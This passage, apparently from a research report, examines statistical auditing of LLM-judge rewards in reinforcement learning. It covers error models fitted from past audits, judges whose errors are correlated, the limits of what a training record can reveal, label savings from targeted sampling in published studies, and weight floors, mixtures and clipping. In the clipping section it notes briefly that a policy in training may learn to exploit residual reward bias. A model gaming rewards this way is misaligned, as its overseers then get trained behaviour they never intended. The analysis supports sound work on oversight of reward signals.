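*Wrong Together* (2026) gives another reason to look at differences between scores. When language models simulated users, disagreement among the models predicted errors in contrasts with an AUROC of 0.87, but the AUROC was 0.16 lower for absolute levels. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. An error that is the same in every country cancels out when countries are compared, so disagreement does not need to detect it. GRPO also uses only differences within a group,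 so disagreement may predict errors in advantages better than errors in rewards, though the study did not test this or examine judges.

### Predicting the residual from past audits

Each audit reveals a residual, Y − f, so the developer can use the audit log to train a model of the judge's errors. The developer fits a function h(x) to predict (Y − f)² and uses √h as the estimate of e. The input x can include all the signals above, as well as the output's length, its topic or the judge's internal activations. With these inputs, h can give the judge's confidence little weight on essays, for example, if it predicts errors poorly there.

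*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate model of this kind for each judge, task and metric to predict whether the judge's score will fall within a set distance of an expert's. The probe in the table above is another such model. Radharapu and colleagues trained it on PPE data, where it was much better calibrated than stated confidence for all six judges. On RewardBench it was worse calibrated than stated confidence for all six, because the test was easier than its training data and it predicted too many errors.

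The developer should not fit h on the same labels that trained the judge. If the judge has memorized those labels, its residuals on them are close to zero, and h will predict tiny errors everywhere. Zrnic and Candès avoid this by training the judge on one part of the data and the error model on the other. They also mention cross-fitting, in which the developer divides the labelled outputs into, say, five parts, and for each part trains a judge on the other four and computes its residuals on the one left out. This wastes fewer labels because every label provides a usable residual. A judge that never trains on expert labels does not need this precaution, but the developer should still test h on audits that were not used to fit it.

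The audit log also contains too many of the outputs that earlier audit rules were more likely to select. In the earlier example, the judge is wrong on 4.9% of the 1,000 outputs. The best rule sends about 59 confident and 41 doubtful outputs to the expert, who finds about 17 errors in 100 audits. Suppose these outputs are mathematics answers, and the developer has also uniformly audited a set of programs on which the judge has the same error rate. If the subject is h's only input, h will learn an error rate of 17% for mathematics and 4.9% for programs, and the mathematics answers will get almost twice the audit probability for no reason.

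To prevent this, the developer weights each audit by 1/q when fitting h, minimizing

Σ (Z_i/q_i) [(Y_i − f_i)² − h(x_i)]².

On average over the draw, this equals the loss from auditing every output. The weights matter less if x includes everything that determined q and if h is flexible enough to use it, because audited and unaudited outputs with the same x then have the same expected residual. The weights also make the fit noisier, so a developer might leave them out in that case.

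Rare errors are hard to learn with or without weights. In the example, the judge is wrong on 1% of the confident outputs, and the expert finds only about six of these errors in every ten batches. The developer needs about 1,100 audits of confident outputs, or 19 batches, to estimate that 1% error rate with a standard error of 30% of its value. Because of the square root, an error of 30% in the rate leads to an error of only about 15% in e.

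Because the policy changes during training, h can go out of date. Zrnic and Candès update their predictor each time they collect a set number of new labels, and a developer can refit h in the same way. But their items come from a fixed population, while a policy in training may start to produce outputs unlike those in the log, so recent audits should count for more. To check h, a developer can take all new outputs with a low predicted error and compare the sum of h over them with the sum of (Z/q)(Y − f)², which is an unbiased estimate of their total squared residual. If the second sum stays above the first for several batches, h is out of date.

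In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of selecting pairs of answers for a judge to label, then using the labels to estimate human preferences. A judge's errors may balance out over a reference sample but not over the selected pairs, because selection changes the mix of pairs. They model the judge's deviations to account for this, and prove that errors in the model can reverse the advantage of the selection rule that would be best if the model were exact. In an audit scheme, the 1/q weights protect the mean reward from such errors, but a bad h can still make targeted auditing noisier than uniform auditing.

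### When experts disagree with each other

The residual also includes the experts' own variation, so the variance-minimizing rule audits an output more when experts disagree about it. Suppose experts split evenly between 0 and 1 on an output and the judge scores it at 0.5, exactly their average. The error size is 0.5, compared with 0.32 for an output that has a clear right answer but on which the judge's verdict is wrong 10% of the time. The rule audits the first output about 1.6 times as often, even though the judge could hardly score it better.

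When experts split evenly between scores of 0 and 1 on an output and the judge gives it 0.5, never auditing that output would give a reward of 0.5 with no noise. But the developer doesn't know that the judge matches the experts' average, so the audit probability q has to be positive. Each audit then replaces 0.5 with 0.5 ± 0.5/q, which gives the reward a variance of 0.25/q, so a higher q means less noise.

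Active learning usually aims instead to find the labels that most improve a model. Another label on an output that experts disagree about improves the model little. Xu, Lu and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty due to limited training data from uncertainty due to people's divided preferences, and use only the first to decide which pairs go to the stronger judge. If a developer set q from such a score, outputs that experts disagree about would rarely be audited, and the noisy labels from those audits would get large weights. Asking k experts about each audited output divides the variance due to their disagreement by k, but auditing k times as many of these outputs does the same for the same price, as long as q stays below 1.

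Random mistakes by experts also make targeting less useful. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if a developer treats fallible human labels as the truth, the estimated error rates measure how often the judge agrees with the annotator. If the expert in the 1,000-output example gives the wrong label 5% of the time, independently of the judge, the two disagree on 5.9% of the confident outputs, where the judge is wrong only 1% of the time, and on 41% of the doubtful ones. The best audit probability for a doubtful output falls from 6.3 times that of a confident one to 2.6 times. Uniform auditing needs only 18% more labels than the best rule, compared with 109% more when the expert is always right.

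### Errors that judges share

Even a judge whose uncertainty is a good guide to its errors makes some errors with high confidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 on 12% to 21% of its errors on preference pairs, and GPT-6's was that high on 25% to 41% of its errors. Other judges can help catch these errors only if they judge the same outputs correctly.

Language-model judges often repeat one another's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident on each of their seven graded sets and checked how three other language-model judges had ruled on the same items. The three gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 cases, or 96%, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so in 95% of cases. For the Decider's most confident errors, the share was 86.5%, compared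 with an expected 48%. Some of these may not be clear errors, because where several people had graded the outputs, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items that had divided the graders.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, their average is as noisy as that of

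k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one.

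When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. The 9.1% error rate gives an error size of 0.30, so outputs that all the judges agree on still need a substantial share of the audits. Kohli deliberately included many items that people find ambiguous, so the error rate under unanimity may be lower on clearer tasks.

Better judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open-weight models, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right on 91% to 93% of preference pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The error correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07.

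Disagreement between two frontier judges is a better guide to their errors than disagreement between a strong judge and a weak one, because the weak judge's own mistakes cause most of the disagreement in the mixed pair. If a frontier judge is wrong 8% of the time and an open-weight judge 34% of the time, roughly the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 37% of pairs. The strong judge is wrong on 14% of those and on 4% of the rest. Two frontier judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, disagree on only 6.5% of pairs, but each is wrong on half of those and on 5% of the rest. Uniform auditing needs about 21% more labels than the best rule based on disagreement for the two frontier judges, and 10% more for the mixed pair. Disagreement between the frontier judges still misses about 60% of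 each judge's errors, because the other judge makes them too.

The policy can share the judge's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. If the policy and the judge have learned the same misconception, the policy will write the wrong answer and the judge will confidently accept it.

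### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record cannot show whether the judge has accepted any incorrect outputs. They assume a fixed judge that accepts or rejects each output and never rejects a correct one. The record contains every prompt, output and verdict, the policy's parameters and gradients, and anything computed from these, but no other information about correctness.

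They also show that this record cannot identify the errors, even if the developer knows that some exist. Given any labeling in which some accepted outputs are correct and others are errors, swapping the two labels among the accepted outputs gives a second labeling that fits the judge's verdicts equally well. With the same random choices, training produces the same outputs, rewards and updates under both labelings. A program that uses the record to predict whether a particular accepted output is correct therefore makes the same prediction under both, and is wrong under one of them. If the program makes random choices, its error probabilities under the two labelings add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

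The same swap shows that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct outputs, because an update that does so in one version of the truth does the opposite in the other. These limits remain if the judge can reject correct outputs, since that only adds more versions that fit the same record.

An uncertainty score computed from the record is the same whether the judge's most confident verdicts are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The score can reasonably guide how audits are distributed, but it cannot justify an audit probability of zero. Adding more judges does not change this, since their scores would also be the same in both cases. But knowledge about the task can rule out some cases. For example, a developer who knows that a correct program must compile can rule out any case in which a program that does not compile counts as correct.

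The main reply to this argument is that expert audits can also rule out versions. A predicted-error model trained on audits uses information missing from the judge's record and may show that the judge is reliable on short proofs and unreliable on long ones. But each label excludes only the versions that conflict with it on that one output. To draw conclusions about other outputs, the developer must assume that the judge's error rate is similar on similar outputs. This assumption gets weaker as the policy's new outputs differ more from the audited ones. If the model sets q to zero for some kind of output, experts stop labeling that kind, so no new labels can show whether the prediction was wrong.

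If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen outputs of one kind and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit). An error rate of 1% means an error size of 0.1, the same as for the confident outputs in the 1,000-output example. The best audit probability for those outputs was about 0.065.

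## How many expert labels does uncertainty-guided auditing save?

Most measured savings come from statistics, where researchers combine a cheap predictor with a limited number of labels to estimate one quantity, such as an approval rate. The predictor takes the place of the judge, and the estimate is the average of the corrected reward formula over all items. Researchers compare three ways of spending the same label budget:

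- Classical estimation labels items at random and ignores the predictor.
- Uniform sampling with predictions also labels items at random, but uses the labels to correct the predictor's average.
- Targeted sampling uses the same predictor and labels an item more often if the predictor is likely to be wrong about it.

Headline figures usually combine the label savings from using predictions with those from targeting. Comparing classical estimation with uniform sampling shows how many labels the predictions save, and comparing uniform with targeted sampling shows how many more targeting saves. A developer who already has a judge gets the savings from predictions by auditing uniformly, so only the savings from targeting are a reason to vary the audit probabilities.

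### Polls, incomes and proteins

Zrnic and Candès tested the methods on three datasets in which every label was already known, and revealed only the labels that the random draw selected. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times at 20 budget sizes and computed 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 90% of repetitions. Coverage, the share of intervals that did contain the true value, was close to 90% or higher for all three methods, so they differed mainly in interval width. To compare the methods by the number of labels they needed, Zrnic and Candès found the budget at which targeted sampling gave the same average width as each alternative.

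The first dataset is a Pew Research Center survey conducted after the 2020 US presidential election. The goal is to estimate the shares of respondents who approved of Joe Biden's and of Donald Trump's political messaging. A decision-tree model, trained on half of the respondents, predicts each answer from age, gender, education, political affiliation and similar characteristics. The sampling probability follows 2 min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of approval, mixed with uniform sampling in the proportion that gave the lowest estimated variance on the training half. This method made the intervals at least about 10% narrower than uniform sampling did.

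The census experiment estimates how income changes with age in California in 2019, controlling for sex. One model predicts income, and a second predicts the size of the first model's error. Each person's probability of being sampled is proportional to this predicted error times a factor for how strongly their label affects the age coefficient. Intervals were almost twice as wide under uniform sampling as under targeted sampling.

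The protein experiment estimates an odds ratio measuring the association between phosphorylation, a chemical modification, and protein regions without a fixed structure. AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structure, supplies the cheap labels, and laboratory measurements supply the expensive ones. The rule is again 2 min(p, 1 − p), mixed equally with uniform sampling.

| Quantity | Labels saved compared with classical | Labels saved compared with uniform | Uniform labels per 100 classical | Targeted labels per 100 classical |
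|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% | 20 | 15 |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% | 40 | 30 |
| Effect of age on income | about 80% | over 60% | 50 | 20 |
| Odds ratio for proteins | over 75% | 20–25% | 32 | 25 |

The last two columns are rough figures calculated from the previous two. The paper highlights a saving of over 80% compared with classical estimation. For Biden's approval, predictions alone cut 100 labels to about 20, and targeting removed another five. Targeting saved a large share of the original labels only in the census experiment.

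Uniform sampling needed about a third more labels than targeted sampling in the poll and protein experiments, and about 150% more in the census experiment. Errors in predicted income can differ enormously between people, while yes-or-no labels limit how much the error size can vary. For the reasons given earlier, the 2 min(p, 1 − p) rule may also have reduced the savings on yes-or-no labels, and a square-root rule might have saved somewhat more.

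None of these figures count the labels that trained the predictors. In the poll and census experiments, that was half of the dataset.

### When the predictor learns along the way

These experiments used the batch version of the method, in which the predictor is fixed, all items are available at once, and a single scale factor makes the sampling probabilities add up to the budget.

The sequential version takes items one at a time and retrains the predictor, and any separate error model, as labels come in. It spreads the label budget evenly, so after a tenth of the items it is allowed to have used a tenth of the labels. The uncertainty-based probability cannot exceed the unused part of this allowance. Low uncertainty on every item would leave labels unused, so at regular intervals the method sets this probability to the whole unused allowance, up to 1, regardless of uncertainty. It also mixes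 in uniform sampling, which keeps the probability positive even after the allowance has been exceeded. The confidence intervals are valid for large samples if the predictor and sampling rule stabilize over time and no single item dominates the sum.

Zrnic and Candès tested this version on the poll, starting from a model trained on only ten answers and updating it after every 100 new ones. For Biden's approval, updating saved about 40% of the labels compared with targeting by the original model, and about 30% compared with uniform sampling. For Trump's, the figures were about 45% and 35%. These figures imply that targeting by the original model needed about a sixth more labels than uniform sampling. A model trained on ten answers predicts its own errors poorly, and relying on its confidence moved labels away from the items that needed them.

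The census experiment started with 100 labelled people and updated the models after every 1,000 new labels. Updating required 32% to 40% fewer labels than not updating and 20% to 30% fewer than uniform sampling. The savings grew with the budget because the models were still improving after 10,000 examples. In both experiments, however, uniform sampling kept the original predictor throughout, so the savings over it came from better predictions as well as better targeting. Those savings would have been smaller against a uniform sampler that also retrained its predictor.

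### Labels from language models

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, applied the sequential idea to text labelled by GPT-4o. They asked GPT-4o for a label and then for the probability that the label was right. As human labels came in, they trained a second model to predict GPT-4o's squared error from its stated confidence, and sampled texts for human labelling in proportion to the square root of that predicted error.

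They also weighted the model's labels by the factor λ described earlier, choosing the value between 0 and 1 that minimised the estimate's variance. Their uniform baseline fixed λ at 1.

The table shows results with 500 human labels, averaged over 100 trials. A gain of 30% means that 500 labels gave the same precision as 650 labels used without a model, a saving of about 23%.

| Quantity | Gain, targeted with tuned λ | Gain, uniform with λ = 1 | Coverage using only GPT-4o's labels |
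|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on perceived politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Odds ratio for headlines on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The intervals based on human labels all had coverage of about 90% or more. GPT-4o's labels alone were unreliable. Even on the headlines, where they agreed with people more than on the other two datasets, the estimated odds ratio pointed in the wrong direction.

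Targeting appears to produce large gains in the first three rows, but the two methods also differ in λ. A robustness test on the headlines helps separate the two effects. Gligorić and colleagues added random noise to the confidence scores until right and wrong labels no longer had significantly different scores. The gain was 43% without noise and 41% with the most noise, while the uniform baseline lost 3%. If nearly useless confidence scores give almost the same gain, most of the advantage on this task must come from something other than targeting. Gligorić and colleagues attribute the robustness to the tuning of λ.

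Tuning λ requires no extra labels, so it makes sense to do this first and then measure what targeting adds. For right-leaning articles, combining the two methods added almost nothing. The gains of 64% and 61% differ by much less than their standard deviations across trials (11 and 9 percentage points).

### Evaluating AI systems with cheap raters

Angelopoulos and colleagues test targeting more cleanly, because they compare the best targeted rule with the best fixed sampling rate for the same judge. Both rules also set the total number of items to score, based on the prices of the judge and the expert. In the baseline, the expert scores every item.

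One task is to estimate how often people using Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, would prefer GPT-4's answer to Claude 2.1's. A small language model is the judge, and the "expert" is the majority of ten verdicts from a larger model. The settings for the sampling rules came from comparisons between other chatbots. To estimate the win rate with a root mean square error of 0.05, the targeted rule needed about 40% of the baseline's budget. But the fixed rate did nearly as well, so most of the saving comes from the predictions.

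One experiment tested whether variation in difficulty would help by keeping only the quarter of comparisons where the judge was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain. Targeting now had a clearer advantage over the fixed rate, as the theory predicts. Yet the total saving was smaller, with the targeted rule needing about 50% of the baseline's budget to reach the same precision. A large total saving therefore doesn't show that targeting works well.

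Three other tasks gave results close to null:

- In question answering, people judged whether an answer was correct and supported by its cited source. The judge was fairly good on average, but its estimated uncertainty varied little, and targeting improved only slightly on the fixed rate.
- When estimating the accuracy of an image classifier, the targeted rule performed about as well as the fixed rate.
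- On multilingual summaries, the judge was poor on nearly everything. Neither rule saved much, and knowing the judge's true errors in advance barely helped.

On several tasks, an ideal rule that used the true errors did much better than the rule based on estimated uncertainty. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that better uncertainty estimates could save many more labels. That is probably too optimistic, because the ideal rule uses each item's actual residual. If a judge is wrong on 10% of a group of outputs that can't be told apart before the audit, the ideal rule can pick out that 10%, but no uncertainty estimate can.

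Without data from a similar evaluation, the first 200 expert labels were used to learn the settings, and the gains over the baseline were smaller but still positive. The fixed rate is also easier to set, since it requires only the judge's average squared error, the variance of the labels and the two prices.

### Quantities built from pairs

A U-statistic averages a function over all pairs of items, or over larger groups, rather than over single items. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, extend targeted sampling to these statistics. They calculate the statistic from predicted labels for all pairs, then add corrections for pairs in which both items have true labels. Each correction has a weight of 1/(q_i q_j), where q_i is the probability of sampling item i, so two items with probabilities of 0.1 give a weight of 100. To reduce the resulting noise,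 they divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs, which introduces a small bias that vanishes in large samples.

Let h(y₁, y₂) be the function of a pair of labels, and let h₁(y) be its average when one label is y and the other is random. The best sampling probability q is proportional to the root mean square difference between h₁ at the true label and the corresponding average at the predicted label, so it no longer follows the plain residual.

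For example, one measure of income inequality is the average absolute difference between two people's incomes. If a prediction for someone near the median is $1,000 too low, correcting it moves that person further from about half of the population and closer to the other half, so their average difference from others hardly changes. Correcting the same error for one of the highest earners changes that person's average difference by almost $1,000. Labels are therefore more useful at the extremes, even if the prediction errors are equally large everywhere. In a simulation of this measure, sampling by the plain residual was more efficient than uniform sampling but less efficient than sampling by the error in h₁.

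The factor h₁ plays the same part here as the gradient norm does in the best audit probabilities for training.

On census incomes, targeting and predictions together saved about 60% of labels compared with classical estimation. They saved less when comparing patients' haemoglobin before and after the start of anaesthesia, and when measuring how well GPT-3.5 preserved the left-to-right order of news articles. On each of these two tasks, they saved about 20% of labels compared with classical estimation and 10% compared with uniform sampling. For the skewness of bicycle rental counts, which depends on groups of three, targeting increased the effective sample size by only about 6% over uniform sampling.

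Wang and colleagues also replaced the haemoglobin predictor with a crude linear model. With 304 labels, uniform sampling had the precision of only 283 classical labels, so using the predictions reduced precision. Targeted sampling had the precision of 362. Targeting improved on uniform sampling by more with this crude predictor than with the better one, the reverse of what happened with the poll model trained on ten answers. The quality of the error estimates probably explains the difference. The poll model's uncertainty estimates came from its own output, while Wang and colleagues learned the haemoglobin errors from labelled data. Targeting can therefore help a lot even when a judge is inaccurate, if its errors are predictable.

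Those error estimates required many labels, however. For the haemoglobin task, Wang and colleagues used 760 labelled cases to build the predictor and the sampling rule, compared with budgets of 76 to 304 labels for the estimate itself. A 10% saving on 304 labels is about 30 labels, so the initial labelling makes sense only if the developer can reuse the error model many times.

### From one estimate to thousands of updates

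Training does allow such reuse, because a run has many batches and every audit adds to the log. The formula for the labels saved within a single batch also applies to training, with the gradient norm included. The fair comparison is again uniform auditing with the same judge and, if the developer tunes λ, the same λ.

The error model is harder to carry over, because the policy's outputs change during training. In the sequential experiments, Zrnic and Candès shuffled a fixed dataset, so labels from the first half were a good guide to errors in the second. The theory behind the sequential intervals requires the predictor and the sampling rule to settle, which may never happen in training. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their estimates could mislead if the texts change over time. Savings measured on a fixed population may therefore shrink or turn into losses, as they did with the poll model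 trained on ten answers.

Training also uses estimates differently from polling. A pollster combines 500 labels into one figure, whereas a developer might spread them over 20 updates with 25 audits each. The noise in each gradient carries over into the parameters. Some of it averages out over later updates, but by then the policy has generated new outputs with the noisy parameters. Confidence intervals that rely on large samples are of little use for an update based on 25 audits.

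Reducing audit noise also helps less when a batch is small, because the gradient varies with the prompts and outputs in the batch. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs and 100 audits, the best probabilities reduced the audit variance of the estimated number of correct outputs by 58%, from 441 to 186. If 80% of outputs are correct on average, the random choice of outputs adds a variance of 160 whether auditing is uniform or targeted. The total then falls by only 42%, from 601 to 346. Uniform auditing still needs the same number of extra labels to match the targeted result, but matching it reduces the total variance by a smaller percentage.

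The number of labels saved in training is the number of extra audits that uniform auditing would need to produce an equally good policy. The Countdown-Code experiment compared unequal and uniform group audits at the same expected budget. Converting the accuracy gain from unequal audits into labels saved would require repeating the uniform run with larger budgets until it reached the same accuracy.

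## What happens when an audit probability is too small?

If the estimated error size for some outputs is far too low, the expert rarely checks them, and the few corrections they receive have very large weights. The rewards are still right on average, but they can be noisier than under uniform auditing. The results below come from single-batch derivations and from experiments that estimate fixed quantities, not from training runs.

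### How a confident mistake becomes a large weight

Take the 1,000 outputs and 100 audits again. The judge is wrong on 1% of the 900 confident outputs and 40% of the 100 doubtful ones, so the true error sizes are 0.1 and about 0.632. Now suppose the error model reports an error size of 0.01 for the confident outputs, which means one error in 10,000 instead of one in 100. Write ê for the reported error size. The reported sizes add up to about 72.2, so making q proportional to ê gives

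- 100 × 0.01/72.2 ≈ 0.014 for a confident output, with a weight of about 72, and
- 100 × 0.632/72.2 ≈ 0.875 for a doubtful one, with a weight of about 1.1.

The audit variance is then about 647, compared with 441 for uniform auditing and 186 for the best rule. Outputs the judge is confident about contribute 641 of this, although the judge makes only nine of its 49 errors on them.

In about 88% of batches, the expert finds none of those nine errors, and the confident outputs keep the judge's scores. In most of the other batches, the expert finds one error, and correcting it counts as correcting 72. The weighted count averages nine over many batches, as it should, but in any single batch it is either zero or at least 72.

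The developer may not notice the problem, because the estimated noise is usually low too. An unbiased estimate of the audit variance is the sum of (1/q)(1/q − 1)(Y − f)² over the audited outputs. When the expert finds no confident errors, this estimate averages about 6. The developer would then report a standard error of about 2.4, although the true one is 25. Small samples cause a milder version of this problem even under uniform auditing. In a simulation in *Don't Match the Noise*, nominal 95% intervals computed from an estimated variance contained the full-audit value 84% of the time with five audits, 92% with 20 and 95% with 150.

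How bad can the estimates be before targeting stops helping? Let u_i = ê_i/e_i be the factor by which the error model misjudges output i. The part of the variance that depends on q becomes

Σ e_i²/q_i = (Σ e_i u_i)(Σ e_i/u_i)/B.

Only differences in u between outputs matter, because a value shared by all of them cancels. An error model that is ten times too optimistic about every output therefore does no harm. Replacing each u by 1/u also leaves the variance unchanged, so reporting an error size of 1 for the confident outputs, ten times too high, would give the same variance of 647, this time because the doubtful outputs would get too few audits.

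In this example, targeting becomes worse than uniform auditing once the reported error size of the confident outputs is more than about 6.3 times too low. The reported error rate is then 40 times too low, for example one error in 4,000 when the true rate is one in 100. A judge that writes its reasoning first can easily give its verdict the corresponding probability of 99.975%.

Underestimating error sizes is more dangerous than overestimating them when only a few outputs are affected. Overestimates for ten outputs can take at most ten audits from the rest, because q cannot exceed 1. But if the estimates for ten outputs are far too low, the rule does not limit those outputs' weights.

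### Floors and linear mixtures

The simplest remedy is a floor, a minimum audit probability for every output:

q_i = max(q_min, c ê_i),

where the developer lowers c until the probabilities add up to B. No weight can then exceed 1/q_min. With a floor of 0.05, the confident outputs get 45 audits and the doubtful ones get 55, and the variance falls from 647 to 204.

Ao and colleagues set a floor p on the audit probability, which limits their square-root formula to values between p and 1. They point out that service teams commonly reserve some capacity for reviewing cases that look easy. If judge scores and labels lie between 0 and 1, the corrected reward lies between 1 − 1/p and 1/p. For p = 0.05, the range is −19 to 20. Their confidence intervals allow for this worst case, so the part of the width that comes from the judge's errors is roughly proportional to 1/p, even if few outputs are at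 the floor. Halving the floor doubles that part, and the developer then needs about four times as many scored outputs to return it to its original size.

Zrnic and Candès mix the targeted probabilities with uniform ones:

q_i^(τ) = (1 − τ) q_i + τ B/N.

An equal mix (τ = 1/2) gives probabilities of about 0.057 and 0.488 in the example, and a variance of about 191. No weight can exceed N/(τB), which is 20 here.

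The mixture also has a guarantee that does not depend on the error model. Each mixed probability is at least (1 − τ) times the targeted one and at least τ times the uniform one. With τ = 1/2, Σ e_i²/q_i is therefore at most twice its value under the better of the two rules, so an equal mix with 200 audits is at least as precise as either rule with 100.

Protection increases the audit variance when the error model is right. The table shows this variance in two cases that the developer cannot tell apart before the audits. In one, the true error size of the confident outputs is 0.1, and in the other it really is 0.01. The table also includes the geometric mixture, explained in the next part.

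| Rule | q, confident | q, doubtful | Largest weight | Variance if true e is 0.1 | Variance if true e is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.014 | 0.875 | 72 | 647 | 12 |
| Floor of 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.550 | 20 | 204 | 34 |
| Equal linear mixture | 0.057 | 0.488 | 18 | 191 | 44 |
| Geometric midpoint | 0.059 | 0.469 | 17 | 189 | 47 |
| Uniform | 0.100 | 0.100 | 10 | 441 | 361 |

The three protected rules increase the variance by 22 to 35 if the error model is right, and reduce it by more than 440 if the model is wrong. They are far better than uniform auditing in both cases.

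A floor or mixture also helps the developer discover that the error model is wrong. The expert finds an error among the confident outputs in about one of every eight batches under the targeted rule, compared with about one of every two under the equal mixture.

If the developer has past labels, they can tune τ instead of setting it to 1/2. Zrnic and Candès choose the τ that minimises Σ (Y_i − f_i)²/q_i^(τ) over past items. Because this sum uses observed residuals, it can expose an overconfident error model. If past audits were not uniform, they need their 1/q weights in this sum, as they do when fitting the error model. A large weight can make this estimate noisy as well, so a developer with few past errors should not let τ go close to zero.

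### Geometric mixtures

A geometric mixture multiplies the two rules instead of adding them:

q_i^(ρ) ∝ q_i^(1−ρ) (B/N)^ρ.

Because B/N is the same for every output, this raises the targeted probabilities to the power 1 − ρ and rescales them to fit the budget. At ρ = 1/2, a hundredfold difference between two audit probabilities shrinks to tenfold.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the best rule makes the audit probability q proportional to √r, where r is the error probability. Making q proportional to r does no better than uniform auditing, because both rules give the same variance. The best rule is the geometric midpoint between these two. A linear mixture of them generally cannot reproduce the square root when r takes more than two values.

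Geometric mixing puts no limit on the weights. A targeted probability of zero stays at zero for every ρ below 1. Suppose the error model in the example gives 0.0001 for the confident outputs instead of 0.01. The geometric midpoint then gives them a weight of about 89, and the variance is 792. The equal linear mixture keeps their weight below 20 and the variance at about 204. A developer who uses a geometric mixture should therefore add a floor.

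### Clipping and self-normalized weights

Floors and mixtures change who gets audited. The developer can instead leave the draw alone and reduce the weights afterwards. Clipping replaces 1/q with a cap W wherever 1/q is larger. The average correction is then min(1, qW)(Y − f), so the mean reward misses the expert's label by

(1 − min(1, qW))(f − Y).

With a cap of 20, qW is about 0.28 for the confident outputs in the example, so 72% of the judge's error on them remains. A wrong answer that the judge scores at 1 gets an average reward of 0.72 instead of 0. The doubtful outputs have weights below the cap, so their errors are fully corrected on average. Clipping leaves bias where the error model is most confident, and a policy in training may learn to exploit that bias.

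Clipping can give a smaller error than the equal linear mixture on a single batch but a larger one when totals are averaged over many batches. It reduces the variance from 647 to about 55. If all nine confident errors are wrong answers that the judge accepted, it also makes the total reward 6.5 too high on average. The root mean square error for one batch is then about 9.9, compared with 13.8 for the mixture, which has no bias. Averaging over batches reduces the noise but not the bias, so for the average total over 20 similar batches, the mean squared error is about 45 with clipping and 10 with the mixture.

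A floor of 0.05 on the audit probability and a cap of 20 on the weight both keep weights at or below 20. The floor sends the expert more of the outputs that the judge is confident about, while the cap discards part of the correction after the developer has paid for the label.

Self-normalized weights, also called Hájek weights, scale all the corrections so that the audit weights add up to the number of outputs. The estimate of the average residual becomes

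Σ (Z_i/q_i)(Y_i − f_i) / Σ (Z_i/q_i).

This is a weighted average of observed residuals, so it cannot fall outside their range. It has a small bias because its denominator is also random. In large samples, the audit variance of the estimated total is about Σ (R_i − R̄)²(1/q_i − 1), where R_i is the residual of output i and R̄ is the average residual. Self-normalizing therefore works well when most residuals are similar. If the judge scored every output 0.3 too high, the estimate would be exact after a single audit.

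Right-or-wrong verdicts are harder to handle because most residuals are zero and a few are large. If all 49 of the judge's errors in the example are wrong answers that it accepted, the approximate variance rises from 647 to 738. The total weight varies widely between batches, depending on how many outputs the judge is confident about the expert happens to check, and dividing by that total adds noise.

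*Don't Match the Noise* uses self-normalized weights in its experiments with non-uniform audits but offers no theory for them. Its audit rates differ by at most a factor of ten between groups, while those in the example differ by a factor of 63, so the experiments do not test weights this uneven.

In training, the developer would have to normalize the weights over a large batch. If they normalize within a group of eight outputs and the expert checks only one, the weights sum to 1/q, and the expert's correction gets a weight of 8 whatever q is. The audit probability cancels out, so the weighting no longer adjusts for unequal auditing.

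### Robust sampling

In their work on robust sampling, Li and colleagues choose the amount of mixing systematically. They define a budget-preserving path, a continuous series of sampling rules from the targeted rule at ρ = 0 to uniform sampling at ρ = 1, all with the same expected number of labels. Linear and geometric mixtures are examples of such paths. If the error sizes were known, the best ρ would minimise Σ e_i²/q_i^(ρ).

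Some targeting often helps even when full targeting is worse than uniform auditing. Li and colleagues show that on a linear path, the best ρ is below 1 whenever Σ q_i e_i² is larger than (B/N) Σ e_i², where q_i is the targeted probability. For right-or-wrong verdicts, these sums are the expected numbers of judge errors that the expert finds under the two rules. In the example, the expert finds about 35 errors per batch under the overconfident rule and 4.9 under uniform auditing. A developer who counted the errors found would think the overconfident rule was much better, although it has the higher variance. From the count, the developer can conclude only that the best rule lies between the two.

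If the targeted rule is proportional to the estimated error sizes ê_i, choosing ρ to minimise Σ ê_i²/q_i^(ρ) always gives ρ = 0, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument that gave the best audit probabilities. This method therefore cannot detect overconfidence in the error model.

Li and colleagues therefore prepare for the worst mistake of a given size. They solve

min over ρ of max over ε of Σ (ê_i² + ε_i)/q_i^(ρ), subject to √(Σ ε_i²) ≤ c.

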